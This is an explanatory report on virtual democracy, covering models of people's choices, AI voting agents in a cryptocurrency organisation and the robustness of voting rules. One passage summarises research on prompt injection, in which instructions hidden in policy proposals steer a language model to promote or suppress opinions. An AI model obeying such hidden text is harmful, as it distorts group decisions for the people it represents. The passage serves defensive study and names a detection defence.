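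If people tossed coins only when they had no preference, splitting those answers equally between the two patients should reproduce the forced group's results. But an equal split gives the more popular patients 77% of the votes, whereas the forced group gave them 83%. Discarding the coin tosses gives 89%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who tossed coins would have chosen the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced, which suggests that they were leaning towards one patient but did not want to act on it.

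McElfresh and colleagues describe a choice between two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Of the 60 people who had to choose, 54 picked the lighter drinker, but 35 of the 62 who could toss a coin did so. A survey that forced everyone to choose would have shown near-unanimity, and a model trained on its answers would learn to penalise one extra drink a week.

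McElfresh and colleagues then built models in which each possible answer has a score. In the simplest, a person tosses a coin when the patients are too similar. If *d* is the difference in value between patients *x* and *y*, then choosing *x* scores *d*, choosing *y* scores −*d*, and the coin scores a fixed threshold λ. With Gumbel noise on each score,

P(coin) = *e*^λ / (*e*^λ + *e*^*d* + *e*^(−*d*)).

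With λ = 1, a person tosses a coin 55% of the time when the difference is 0.5 and 27% of the time when it is 2. In other versions, people toss a coin when both patients have a strong claim, when neither does, when the patients are very different, or when neither patient is better on every feature.

The researchers fitted these models to 106 people who had each answered 40 questions and used the coin at least once. No single explanation suited everyone. The model based on similarity fitted best for 29 people and the one based on two strong claims for 22. A neural network fitted best for 30, but it predicted new answers badly for many of the others and didn't explain why people were undecided. Each model learned from only 20 answers, so these classifications are rough.

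The reason a person's answers change matters for the vote. Someone who finds two patients nearly identical may not mind if a model picks the one with the slightly higher score. Someone who thinks both have a strong claim may believe a lottery is the only fair way to choose, and a model that picks one of them goes against that belief.

Predicting when a person will be undecided is also difficult. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) used answers from the same research. A small neural network correctly predicted 77% of the forced choices, but only 67% of the answers when the coin was an option. Language models trained on the answers missed more than three quarters of the coin tosses.

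### Can outside advice change the answers?

Participants in these projects may see a description of their own model, as they did in Pittsburgh. If the description influences them, their later answers may agree with the model because they read it, and not because the model was accurate. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with false feedback. Every choice was between a patient who would live longer and one with more dependents. They told people that an AI had found that they cared a lot about either patients' life expectancy or patients' dependents, but the program had picked the statement at random.

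In the first experiment, 91 people made ten choices, received the feedback and then made the same ten choices again. The feedback had no detectable effect. In the second, 322 people filled in a questionnaire and got the feedback before making any choices. Those told that they favoured life expectancy chose the longer-lived patient 56% of the time on average, compared with 45% in a group that got no feedback. The difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

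The third experiment, with 369 people, attributed some of the feedback to "expert psychologists". People who were told that, according to the psychologists, they favoured life expectancy chose the longer-lived patient 60% of the time, clearly more than the 40% without feedback. When the same statement was attributed to an AI, the figure was 45%, and the difference from 40% could easily be chance. Feedback about dependents had no clear effect in any of the experiments, whoever it was attributed to.

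The evidence that a supposed AI can shift moral choices is therefore weak. The evidence that experts can is stronger but limited to one feature. People may also be harder to influence once they have made some choices themselves, although the first experiment differed from the others in several ways. In Pittsburgh, participants answered the 50 test questions before the researchers showed them their models. This is the right order, because a researcher who explains a model in person may have the authority of an expert and might influence the answers.

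### Checks before a model votes

The simplest check is to repeat a few questions, including some where the choice is close, with the patients or organisations in a different order. Repeating them both in the same sitting and a week later helps to distinguish wavering from a change of view. If people contradict themselves as often in the same sitting as after a week, they are probably wavering, but if they do so more often after a week, their views may be changing.

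Ten repeated questions are too few to judge one person precisely. Someone who would agree with their earlier answers 76% of the time in the long run could easily score 60% or 90%. Designers can more safely pool everyone's results to estimate the limit on accuracy and use individual scores only to decide whom to ask again. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that repetition also can't detect a consistent misunderstanding. A participant who reads "years of life gained" as the patient's total remaining years may still answer consistently, so designers should also ask people to explain a few of their choices.

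The next step is to add an "unsure" button. Flanigan and Si's simulations suggest that a single button is enough for learning a person's weights. But to decide how the model should vote, designers also need to ask a short follow-up question about whether the options were too similar, both deserving, or described in too little detail.

Designers should also refit the model after the participant has had time to reflect, as some participants in Pittsburgh did, and test it on later answers. Boerstler and colleagues think a single session is enough when 80% to 90% stability is acceptable, but not for decisions as serious as who gets a kidney.

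Finally, a model can abstain when its confidence is low. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested this with models that filled in surveys for online workers. A model answered a question only if its confidence was above 75%, and otherwise passed it to the worker. The models answered 51% of the questions. A busy charity can't send half of its comparisons back to volunteers, but a model could treat the two options as tied in those cases.

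In the Pittsburgh type of model, 75% confidence corresponds to a difference of about 0.95 between two options' values. The imaginary volunteer's model, which gave four organisations values of 1.7, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.1, would still rank the first above the third, with 82% confidence. It would tie the first and second, because its confidence in their order is only 64%. Designers can check the threshold against new answers. When the model's confidence is 75%, the person should choose the predicted option about three times in four.

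Abstention would reduce the influence of people who answer inconsistently, because their fitted weights tend to be smaller and their models would therefore produce more ties. Designers should count the ties for each person and each stakeholder group before voting starts.

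## Using language models to predict a person's vote

A fitted formula works only if the same short list of features can describe every option. A designer can describe food pantries or kidney patients this way, but there is no obvious way to reduce a tax proposal or an opinion about abortion to such a list. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can read these options as people wrote them. Designers give the model a record of a person and ask how that person would vote. The record may contain past choices, written opinions or just the person's age, education and politics. Designers can put the record in the *prompt*, the text that the model reads before it answers, or they can *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on people's actual choices.

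In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) tried the first method, which they relate to virtual democracy. They asked 100 US residents to write about abortion policy, rate five statements from 0 to 6 and explain each rating. OpenAI's GPT-4o then predicted a person's rating of one statement from everything they had written except their response to that statement. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When a person had rated two statements differently, the predictions put the statements in the right order 87% of the time. When two people had rated the same statement differently, the predictions put the people in the right order 83% of the time, so the model was not just recognising popular statements.

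A language model can also predict votes on options that did not exist when the person answered. Fish and colleagues used predicted ratings to select five newly generated statements, then matched each person in a separate sample of 100 to one of the five. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

Asking people fewer questions does not always save them effort. The first 100 participants answered only a handful of questions but took a median of 26 minutes, which is still less than the hour that participants in Pittsburgh spent on comparisons.

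The main drawback of using a language model is that people have no formula to inspect. Participants in Pittsburgh could look at a graph of their model and object that it gave points for size. Nobody can read a person's priorities from a language model's billions of parameters. The model can generate a reason when prompted, but that reason may not describe how it arrived at the prediction. People can still correct a single vote or add an instruction in plain words, but they can't check the whole policy at once.

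These tests all measure whether a model votes as the person would. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) calls such a model a delegate, and argues that designers should also consider trustees, which would vote in a person's best interests even against their immediate preferences. A trustee would be much harder to check, because a disagreement with the person would no longer count as an error.

### Predicting choices between policies in Brazil

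*Augmented democracy* is the idea that each citizen could have a software agent that votes on individual policies, so that citizens need not accept a party's whole programme. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested whether language models could predict such votes. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, a website showed visitors pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, and asked which they preferred. The paper's data from this website cover 67 proposals and 8,719 choices by 267 people, about 33 each.

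The researchers fine-tuned six language models on data from half of the participants and tested them on the other half. The most accurate, LLaMA-2 7B, predicted 77% of the choices, and GPT-3.5 Turbo came second with 70%. An older and much smaller language model did no better than chance.

A simpler method is to assume that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The language models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For left-wing participants and proposals from Lula's programme, the rule was right 71% of the time, and every language model was right at least 80% of the time. The models also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule can't predict.

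However, the models had only the profiles of the people in the test. Two 26-year-old left-wing men with master's degrees in Rio de Janeiro would get the same predicted votes, even if they disagreed about privatisation. A 77% success rate is impressive when the person has answered no policy questions, but it measures how well a model predicts the votes of a type of person, while virtual democracy is supposed to record how individuals differ from their type.

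All six models predicted left-wing participants more accurately than conservatives and centrists, and graduates more accurately than people without a degree, even when the training data was balanced across these groups. In a vote, the models would therefore represent some groups less faithfully, even though everyone would nominally have one vote. Some predictions also depended on which proposal came first, and in some cases fewer than 70% stayed the same when the order changed. A designer could query the model with both orders and treat contradictory answers as a tie.

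Gudiño and colleagues calculated each proposal's *win rate* across the whole group, which is the share of its comparisons that it won. They then tested how well a small sample could reproduce the win rates for all 267 participants. A 5% sample, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in win rates between proposals. Adding a language model's predictions for some of the other participants raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. The estimates improved further when GPT-3.5 Turbo also learned from some of each person's choices.

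The gain is large partly because the small sample contained so little information. Thirteen people would have made about 425 choices, so each proposal would have appeared only about 13 times. Predictions are most useful when few people have answered, but designers then have the fewest real answers to check them against.

Gudiño-Rosero's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, extends this work. Its first chapter is based on the Brazilian study and reports the same accuracies, so it adds no new evidence about predicting individuals' votes. In the second chapter, Gudiño-Rosero builds agents of individual Swiss lawmakers from their legislative records, then has the agents from each party deliberate to test whether the resulting statements cover more of the views within the party than its official communications do.

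The third chapter matters more for voting, because it covers *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a text that a language model will read. Using data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom, Gudiño-Rosero simulated attacks meant to promote some opinions, suppress others or redirect the group's consensus. The attacks' success depended on how opinion was divided and on the attacker's rhetoric. Reasoning made the system more robust, and the thesis also tests a defence that includes detecting injected instructions. People who write policy proposals want them to pass, so they have a motive to hide instructions in proposals that a language model will read. A formula that uses only travel times and poverty rates is not vulnerable to this.

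### Whose priorities does a language model follow?

A language model also has its own tendencies, which may differ from those of the person it represents. Dickerson and colleagues looked for such differences by giving nine models the same choices between kidney patients that people had faced in earlier studies. The models mostly agreed with people when one patient clearly had the stronger claim. On controversial questions, the models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours, and less to waiting time and obesity.

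The models were also more rigid than people. The 289 people in Freedman and colleagues' survey generally gave age more weight than drinking, but they might still choose an older patient over a young heavy drinker with cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. When patients differed only in their number of dependents, Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike most people, tended to favour the one with fewer.

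Asking the same model many times does not produce a varied electorate either. Across 14 questions, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the language models, which each answered the whole set 60 times. The models also rarely chose to toss a coin when given the option, whereas people often did. Replacing the coin toss with answers such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

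Fine-tuning made language models' choices more like people's. Dickerson and colleagues trained four models, only one of them from the original nine, on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on each person's last ten. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% to 77% accuracy, about the same as a decision tree trained on the same answers. The models began to favour lighter drinkers and patients with more dependents, as people did. They also began to choose coin tosses, but more than 60% of these were on questions where the person had chosen a patient.

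This training pooled everyone's answers and produced one model of the whole group. To see whether a language model could learn one person's views, the researchers put 20 of that person's choices in the prompt and asked the model to predict the other 20. For comparison, they fitted two small conventional models to the 20 choices used in the prompt. The table gives the accuracy of five of the eight language models and both conventional models.

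| Model | Without the person's choices | With 20 of the person's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 51% |
| Decision tree fitted to the person | – | 77% |
| Small neural network fitted to the person | – | 82% |

Four of the eight language models improved with the examples and four got worse. The 20 choices must have contained enough information to model a person fairly well, since the small neural network did so, but the language models failed to use that information. These language models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may learn more from the same examples.

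The kidney studies and the abortion survey suggest that formulas and language models suit different tasks. The kidney studies describe each patient with a short list of numbers, and a formula can learn how someone weighs them from a few dozen answers. In the abortion survey, people explained their views at length, and GPT-4o could use the explanations. Where the options already have good features, as at 412 Food Rescue, there is little reason to replace a formula that people can inspect with a language model.

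### Accurate predictions can distort a group's opinion

Accuracy is usually averaged over individual votes, but a decision depends on the vote totals. Suppose five volunteers and five pantry workers consider a proposal to serve the poorest neighbourhoods first, and four in each group support it. Suppose also that three programs each predict eight of the ten votes correctly.

| | Errors | Volunteers in favour | Pantry workers in favour | Everyone in favour | Largest group error |
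|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual votes | – | 80% | 80% | 80% | – |
| Program A | One volunteer's yes becomes no, another's no becomes yes | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Program B | One volunteer's yes becomes no, one pantry worker's no becomes yes | 60% | 100% | 80% | 20 points |
| Program C | Two volunteers' yes votes become no | 40% | 80% | 60% | 40 points |

Program A's errors cancel out. Program B predicts the overall result correctly but also predicts a disagreement between the groups that doesn't exist, and Program C predicts that the volunteers oppose a proposal that most of them support. Lequeu and colleagues measure these errors in group approval as *consensus distortion*. For each proposal, they take the largest difference between any group's actual and predicted approval, shown in the last column of the table, and then average these differences over all the proposals.

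They measure accuracy by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates on yes votes and on no votes. Program C would score highest on this measure, even though it would do the most harm. It correctly predicts six of the eight yes votes and both no votes, for a score of 87.5%, while A and B each score 69%.

Lequeu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in real data. They tested several methods, from copying the votes of similar people to training neural networks, on 14 online consultations, including four new ones with nearly 90,000 participants and more than a million votes. They trained each method on 70% of the votes and kept 15% for the final test. The most accurate method ranked sixth on consensus distortion. Across methods and consultations, differences in accuracy accounted for only 13% of the variation in distortion between political groups. Even the best method had an average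 distortion of 21.7 percentage points.

Lequeu and colleagues also checked whether filling in the missing votes with predictions kept each proposal's approval rate within the range implied by its recorded votes. For example, if 16 of 20 recorded votes are in favour, the approval rate among all participants is probably between 58% and 92%. No method passed this check for more than 95% of the proposals in any consultation. Having more recorded votes per person made the predictions more accurate and reduced distortion, but hardly improved the results of this check.

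These figures may make the methods look somewhat worse than they are. If only five members of a group have test votes on a proposal, a single error can move the group's approval by 20 points, and the measure is always based on the worst group. The second check assumes that the people who voted on a proposal are typical of those who did not. If supporters were more likely to vote on it, a prediction outside the range could be correct. But neither problem explains why the more accurate methods reduced distortion so little.

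Lequeu and colleagues asked only one language model, the small Qwen3-8B, to predict votes directly, and only in three consultations. The largest consultation would have required about 250 million predictions. A charity with 23 voters would need far fewer, but it should still check the predicted vote totals. All the participants in the last round in Pittsburgh received the same 50 test comparisons, so real and predicted majorities can be compared, both overall and within each stakeholder group.

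### AI delegates with real votes

Most attempts to give AI a role in elections have involved a single AI candidate for everyone. Gudiño and colleagues describe an "AI mayor" in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, that received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. Personal delegates have been tried in Arbitrum DAO, an online organisation that helps govern a cryptocurrency network. Its members vote with tokens called ARB, and more tokens give a member more votes.

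In September 2024 the DAO agreed to lend the voting power of 7 million ARB from its treasury to a pool run by a group called Event Horizon. The pool was meant to encourage people with few tokens to vote by giving them a share of that voting power. According to Event Horizon's *The mission*, a report written about halfway through the one-year trial, only 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal in the first six months. Users said that following the debates took too much time.

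Event Horizon then introduced AI agents. A user answered a few questions in under two minutes, and the agent voted on proposals from then on, based on the user's preferences, the text of each proposal and the discussion on the DAO's forum. Users could see in advance how their agent would vote, read its reasons and tell it to vote differently. The number of voters rose from 10 to 150 in two weeks, and each of them controlled about 43,000 ARB. Only about 280 voters outside the pool voted with more than 1,000 ARB.

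These numbers show that people will set up an agent, but Event Horizon doesn't report how often the agents voted as their users wanted. It asks whether readers would prefer 10 people voting by hand or 10,000 agents that are 90% accurate, and says it makes no meaningful difference whether a person or an agent casts the vote. The answer depends on how the errors are distributed. If 55% of users support a proposal and each agent has an independent 10% chance of getting its user's vote wrong, about 54% of the agents will vote for it. If all the errors fall on supporters, only 45% will, and the proposal fails. Agents that run on the same language model could well make the same mistakes.

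*DAO-AI* (2025) reports an apparently better result for a single AI agent in simulated DAO votes. The agent agreed with the final outcome about 93% of the time, compared with 77% for the average human voter. But agreement with the outcome is a poor test of representation, because a person who often votes with the minority needs a delegate that does the same.

Giving so much voting power to anyone who answers a few questions also encourages cheating. When fake accounts got past its identity check, Event Horizon responded by blocking disguised internet connections and watching for many agents from one location. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) studies, in theory, how real users may strategically choose what to reveal to the AI that represents them.

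The safeguards limited what the agents could decide. In another forum post, Event Horizon said it could intervene directly in an agent's vote and freeze groups of suspicious agents. A separate body that held the tokens could veto the pool's vote. Event Horizon also proposed that the pool abstain whenever a vote was contentious and the pool was likely to decide it. Under that rule, the agents' votes would still count towards the minimum turnout but would rarely change a result.

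The DAO had approved a plan to involve more people, not AI agents. In May 2025, L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* asked members to approve the change formally and to choose between keeping the 7 million ARB, cutting it to 100,000 or ending the trial. L2BEAT, a voting delegate in the DAO, liked the experiment but wanted it to continue with too few votes to change an outcome. Event Horizon supported holding the vote. One member was sceptical of AI agents but wanted to keep the full amount because the DAO was already struggling to reach its minimum turnout. In the same discussion, a delegate who voted for the cut argued that the results did not justify so many votes and that a change of purpose required fresh consent. Another delegate voted to end the trial because it no longer served the purpose members had approved.

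## Choosing a voting rule

For every donation, the program in Pittsburgh produces 23 predicted rankings of the recipient organisations, one from each participant's model. It then needs a voting rule to combine them, and two reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same rankings.

The project uses the Borda count, which gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. With *m* options, the score of option *x* is therefore

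B(*x*) = Σ (*m* − position of *x* in the voter's ranking), added up over all voters.

In the earlier example of the carload of bread, the shelter got its four points because two of the three voters ranked it above the pantry and two ranked it above the after-school programme.

Majority-based rules begin with the same counts but keep only the winner of each pair. Under Copeland's method, for example, an option gets one point for each rival it beats, regardless of the margin. The shelter beats both its rivals by two votes to one, so it wins under this method too.

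Majority preferences can form a cycle. If one voter ranks the options A, B, C, a second B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority-based rules differ in how they handle such cycles. When there are no cycles or ties, they all return the ranking that the majorities imply, so Kahng and colleagues call them *pairwise-majority consistent*.

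The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable requirements. Kahng and colleagues looked for a requirement that matters especially in virtual democracy, where the voting rule receives predictions instead of real votes. They asked which rules would usually give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones.

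### A model of prediction errors

To answer this, they needed to describe how predictions go wrong. They assume that each person has a true ranking σ* and that the program's prediction σ scatters around it. If *d* is the number of pairs that the prediction puts in the wrong order, then

P(σ) = φ^*d* / *Z*,

where φ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the amount of error, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra reversed pair multiplies the probability by φ. With three options and φ = 0.5, the prediction is exactly right 38% of the time. Each of the two rankings with one reversed pair has a probability of 19%, each of the two with two reversed pairs 10%, and the complete reversal 5%.

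This is the Mallows model, which Colin Mallows published in 1957. Researchers normally use it for voters who are all trying to perceive one correct ranking. Here each person has their own true ranking, and the program estimates it imperfectly. Kahng and colleagues think the model suits this purpose unusually well because it measures error by counting the pairs ranked in the wrong order, and the program is trained and tested on pairs.

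Their preference models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly. The simplest assumption is that this figure applies to options next to each other in a person's ranking. The probability of ordering such a pair correctly is 1/(1 + φ), so φ would be 0.11. But then the program would almost never reverse two options 30 places apart, which seems unrealistically accurate.

Kahng and colleagues therefore add a second number, κ, and suppose that the comparisons were between a person's first choice and the option in position κ. The accuracy is then

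β = κ / (1 − φ^κ) − (κ − 1) / (1 − φ^(κ−1)).

With κ = 2 this gives the same φ as before. With κ = 10, 90% accuracy implies a φ of about 0.71, and the program orders neighbours correctly only 58% of the time. Nobody knows the right value of κ, so the researchers prove their main result for all values. Larger values seem more realistic for Pittsburgh, where each question paired two randomly generated organisations that would usually be far apart in a ranking of hundreds. A model that is right about 90% of such pairs may be close to guessing between two organisations that the person finds almost equally deserving.

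### What the two theorems establish

The first theorem concerns the Borda count. Suppose that, in the true rankings, option *x* has a higher average score per voter than option *y*, and that the gap is at least 2*s*. For any accuracy β above one half and any ε above 0, there is a constant *T* such that whenever *s* ≥ *T*κ log κ,

P(*x* still scores higher than *y* in the predicted rankings) ≥ 1 − ε^*n*,

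where *n* is the number of voters. The chance of a swap therefore falls exponentially as voters are added. With ε = 0.5 and 23 voters, it would be about one in eight million.

That figure applies only if the gap is large enough, and the theorem does not give the value of *T*. The theorem shows how the risk changes as the number of voters grows, but a designer can't use it to calculate the risk for two particular organisations.

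In the proof, the chance that a prediction for a single voter places an option *s* or more positions too low is at most φ^*s*/(1 − φ), which is 9% for ten positions when φ = 0.7. For an option's average score to fall by *s*, the *n* models must together place it a total of *n* × *s* positions too low. If their errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the product quickly becomes tiny. Two options whose averages differ by 2*s* can swap only if the leader falls by at least *s* or the other rises by at least *s*.

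The second theorem shows that majority-based rules lack this kind of protection. For any φ between 0 and 1, any δ above 0, at least three options and any sufficiently large number of voters, Kahng and colleagues construct true rankings in which every pair has a clear winner, by a margin that grows in proportion to *n*, and there are no cycles. Yet with probability at least 1 − δ, the majorities among the predicted rankings imply a different order.

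To illustrate their construction with numbers, suppose there are 100 voters and 40 options, and φ is 0.7. Eighty voters rank X first and Y second, while the other 20 rank Y first and X last. X and Y are adjacent in the 80 voters' rankings, so only 59% of their models, about 47, still put X ahead. The other 20 voters rank the two options at opposite ends, so their models almost never get the order wrong. Y can therefore expect to win by 53 votes to 47, although 80 voters prefer X. Adding voters in the same proportions makes the wrong result more certain, because X's predicted share converges to about 47%.

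A majority-based rule counts a slight preference as much as a strong one, and slight preferences are the ones that models get wrong most often. Under the Borda count, swapping two adjacent options in a voter's ranking changes each option's score by only one point.

In this example, however, the Borda count ranks Y above X even when it uses the true rankings. X averages 31.2 points and Y 38.2, because 20 voters put X last. The errors don't change the Borda result, but four fifths of the voters prefer X to Y. Robustness in this sense means only that a rule gives the same result with predicted rankings as with true ones. A rule that always chose the first organisation in alphabetical order would be robust too. Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that their two theorems are not directly comparable, since the margin between options is measured in points in one and in votes in the other. The theorems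 give designers who already accept the Borda count a reason to trust it with predictions, but they don't establish whether the 80 voters or the 20 should prevail.

### The simulations

Because the first theorem gives no usable numbers, Kahng and colleagues also simulated elections with 100 voters and 40 options. They generated a set of true rankings and many noisy versions of it, then recorded how often each pair of options swapped places under the Borda count. They repeated this for values of φ from 0.1 to 0.9.

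When all the true rankings scattered around one common ranking, no options swapped for φ up to 0.3. At φ = 0.4, even options with nearly equal scores swapped less than 1% of the time. At φ = 0.9, such options swapped about half the time, but the rate fell quickly as the gap in average score grew.

Under the Mallows formula, φ = 0.7 corresponds to about 90% accuracy on randomly chosen pairs from 40 options, and φ = 0.8 to about 83%. The trained models in Pittsburgh averaged 83% in Lee and colleagues' final test. At these levels of error, options with nearly equal scores swapped places a third of the time or more. These swaps matter less because the dispatcher sees twelve organisations and not just the winner, so a swap between third and fourth place changes little. A swap between twelfth and thirteenth still removes an organisation from the list.

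Disagreement among the voters makes close scores more common. In another set of simulations, about half the true rankings were scattered around one order and half around its reverse. The two groups largely cancelled out, so most options had similar averages. Some pairs of options swapped places about 40% of the time even at φ = 0.4. A charity could face many near-ties if some of its stakeholders prioritise short drives and others prioritise poor neighbourhoods.

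The food project also has 23 voters rather than 100, so random errors in the average scores would be about twice as large. The simulations covered only the Borda count, so it is unknown how often majority-based rules would go wrong on ordinary preferences, as opposed to the specially constructed ones in the second theorem.

### Errors that all the models share

The first theorem multiplies probabilities across voters, which is valid only if the models' errors are independent. Independence is doubtful when all the models use the same features.

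Suppose each model misplaces a food pantry by about five positions, independently and at random. Averaging over 23 voters shrinks the error to about one position, and averaging over 2,300 shrinks it to about a tenth of a position. Now suppose the pantry takes days to hand out its food. People in the 2017 interviews cared about speed, but none of the eight features records it. If every participant would rank this pantry ten places lower if they knew, then every model ranks it ten places too high, and so does the average, even with 2,300 voters. No voting rule can correct this, because the fact is missing from all the votes.

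The form of the models can cause shared errors too. The linear models of the participants who favoured medium-sized organisations probably all underrate the same organisations. The Mallows model also uses one value of φ for everybody, while the accuracy of the trained models ranged from 56% to 94%.

Lee and colleagues have the data to partly check whether the models' errors are independent, since 14 people answered the same 50 test questions. If they were, two or three of the 14 models would be wrong on a typical question. If most of the models were wrong in the same direction on some questions, that would suggest they all lack something. The check would not detect a missing feature like speed, because the test questions described the organisations with the same eight features. Designers could look for missing features by showing participants real organisations, with everything the charity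 knows about them.

### How a losing option can decide the result

The most serious objection to the Borda count would apply even if every prediction were perfect. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

| | Points from the three voters | Points from the two voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| C | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

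B wins, although a majority of voters rank A first. If C drops out, each voter gives one point to their preferred option, and A wins by three points to two. All five voters rank C below B, so C has no serious claim to win, yet including it changes the winner from A to B.

A defender of the Borda count can reply that B is the better compromise, because everyone ranks it first or second while two of the five voters rank A last. On this view, including C is useful because it shows that those two voters would accept almost anything before A. But the points reflect how many options voters rank between A and B, not how strongly they feel. The two voters may find all three options nearly equal. In Pittsburgh, adding a third organisation to the charity's list could change the order of two food pantries.

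Majority-based rules are less vulnerable, because removing losing options can change the winner only when no option beats every other. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with five options in which half the voters rank them *x*, *u*, *v*, *y*, *w* and half rank them *y*, *w*, *x*, *u*, *v*. Both the Borda count and Copeland's method choose *x*, but if *u* and *v* drop out, both choose *y*.

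Near-identical options make the problem worse for the Borda count. In the table, every voter places C directly below B, as they might if C were a slightly worse copy of B. One such copy is enough to overturn a three-to-two majority for A. With nine copies, B would win by 91 points to 90 even if nine of ten voters preferred A.

Near-copies are plausible at 412 Food Rescue. Two pantries on the same street have almost the same travel time and the same figures for income, poverty and food access. If they also have similar numbers of clients and similar donation histories, every model will rank them close together. An organisation that registered its branches separately could raise one of them above a rival without changing anyone's opinion. Designers could check for this effect by removing one of each pair of near-copies and running the vote again.

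### Could participants cheat?

Voters can also exploit the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If the three voters who prefer A falsely rank B last, A wins with six points to C's five and B's four.

Such a trick is harder in a virtual vote because participants never rank real organisations. They answer questions about invented ones, long before anyone knows which donations will come in. Lee and colleagues argue, but did not test, that a single person's influence on future cases is therefore too indirect to exploit.

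The argument is convincing for tricks that depend on knowing the rival, but a participant doesn't need to foresee individual donations to gain from dishonest answers. Someone who works at a large pantry knows its size and the poverty rate around it, and neither changes much from week to week. This person could raise the pantry in their model's ranking for every future donation by always choosing organisations that resemble it. Eight of the 23 participants came from recipient organisations. Each has only a small share of the vote, and those from different kinds of organisations would favour different features, so the combined effect may be modest.

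*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) proposes a general method for decisions with several stakeholders, but it assumes that everyone reports their preferences honestly and leaves manipulation for future research. An experiment in another setting, hiring, suggests that instructions can reduce manipulation. *Computational Perspectives on Democracy* (Kahng, 2021) reports that participants who assessed one another's work ranked least strategically when the researchers explained the consequences.

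As a simple check, the designers could compare where each recipient's model ranks that person's own organisation with where the other models rank it. A large difference would show which recipients might be answering in their own interest. It would not prove dishonesty, since people may sincerely believe in the kind of work they do.

### Merging the voters beforehand

The system that Noothigattu and colleagues built for self-driving cars avoids the choice of voting rule. After fitting a set of weights β*ᵢ* to the answers of each of the 1,303,778 Moral Machine respondents, the researchers took the average:

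β̂ = (β₁ + β₂ + ... + β*ₙ*) / *n*.

In an emergency, the car calculates β̂·*x* for each available option and chooses the highest.

The merged model is a random utility model, so it assigns a probability to each possible ranking of the options. Noothigattu and colleagues treat these rankings as an electorate in which a ranking's probability is its share of the votes. If *x* has a higher mean value than *y*, any ranking with *x* above *y* gets at least as many votes as the same ranking with the two swapped. They prove that the option with the highest mean value therefore wins or ties under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. The Borda count and Copeland's method meet these conditions. With this electorate, removing a losing option doesn't change the winner under either rule.

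Averaging the weights has these advantages, but it is already a way of combining opinions, and it doesn't give everyone an equal say. Suppose two people's models each score *x* above *y* by 0.5, while a third person's model scores *y* above *x* by 2. *x* would win a vote by two to one, but *y* wins in the averaged model because the mean difference is (0.5 + 0.5 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.33. The size of a person's weights mostly reflects how consistently they answered, so averaging gives more influence to people who answered consistently.

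Even that interpretation is unreliable when there is little data. Moral Machine respondents answered about 14 questions each, and the model has 23 features. With so few answers, many different sets of weights can usually match every answer, and making those weights larger always improves the fit slightly. A person's influence may then depend on technical details such as when the fitting program stops.

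To measure how much merging changed decisions, Noothigattu and colleagues took 3,000 test cases and compared the merged model's choice with a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. These high rates show only that merging changed few decisions. The researchers could not check what the actual respondents would have chosen, but they tested the earlier step of fitting the individual models on simulated voters, whose true preferences they knew. Models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter produced the right winner 84.3% of the time, and models fitted to 100 comparisons did so 92.4% of the time. The rate is probably lower for respondents who gave only 14 answers.

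### Fitting one model to everyone's answers

When designers fit a single model to pooled answers, as Freedman and colleagues did in their work on kidney patients, the fitting program still has to resolve disagreements, so it can be judged by the properties expected of a good voting rule. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) examines four such properties for models that give each option its own score without using features.

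| Property | Meaning | Does the pooled model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | If *a* does better than *b* head to head and against every other option, *a* does not rank below *b* | Yes |
| Monotonicity | An extra answer for *a* over *b* never lowers *a* or raises *b* relative to any other option | Yes |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majorities form a ranking, the model returns it | No |
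| Separability | If two groups' models both rank *a* above *b*, so does the model of their combined answers | No |

In their example of the third property, *a* beats *b* by three answers to two and *c* by three to two, while *b* beats *c* by ten to one. The majorities imply the order *a*, *b*, *c*, but the fitted model puts *b* first, because the program raises *b*'s score above *a*'s to account for *b*'s lopsided win over *c*.

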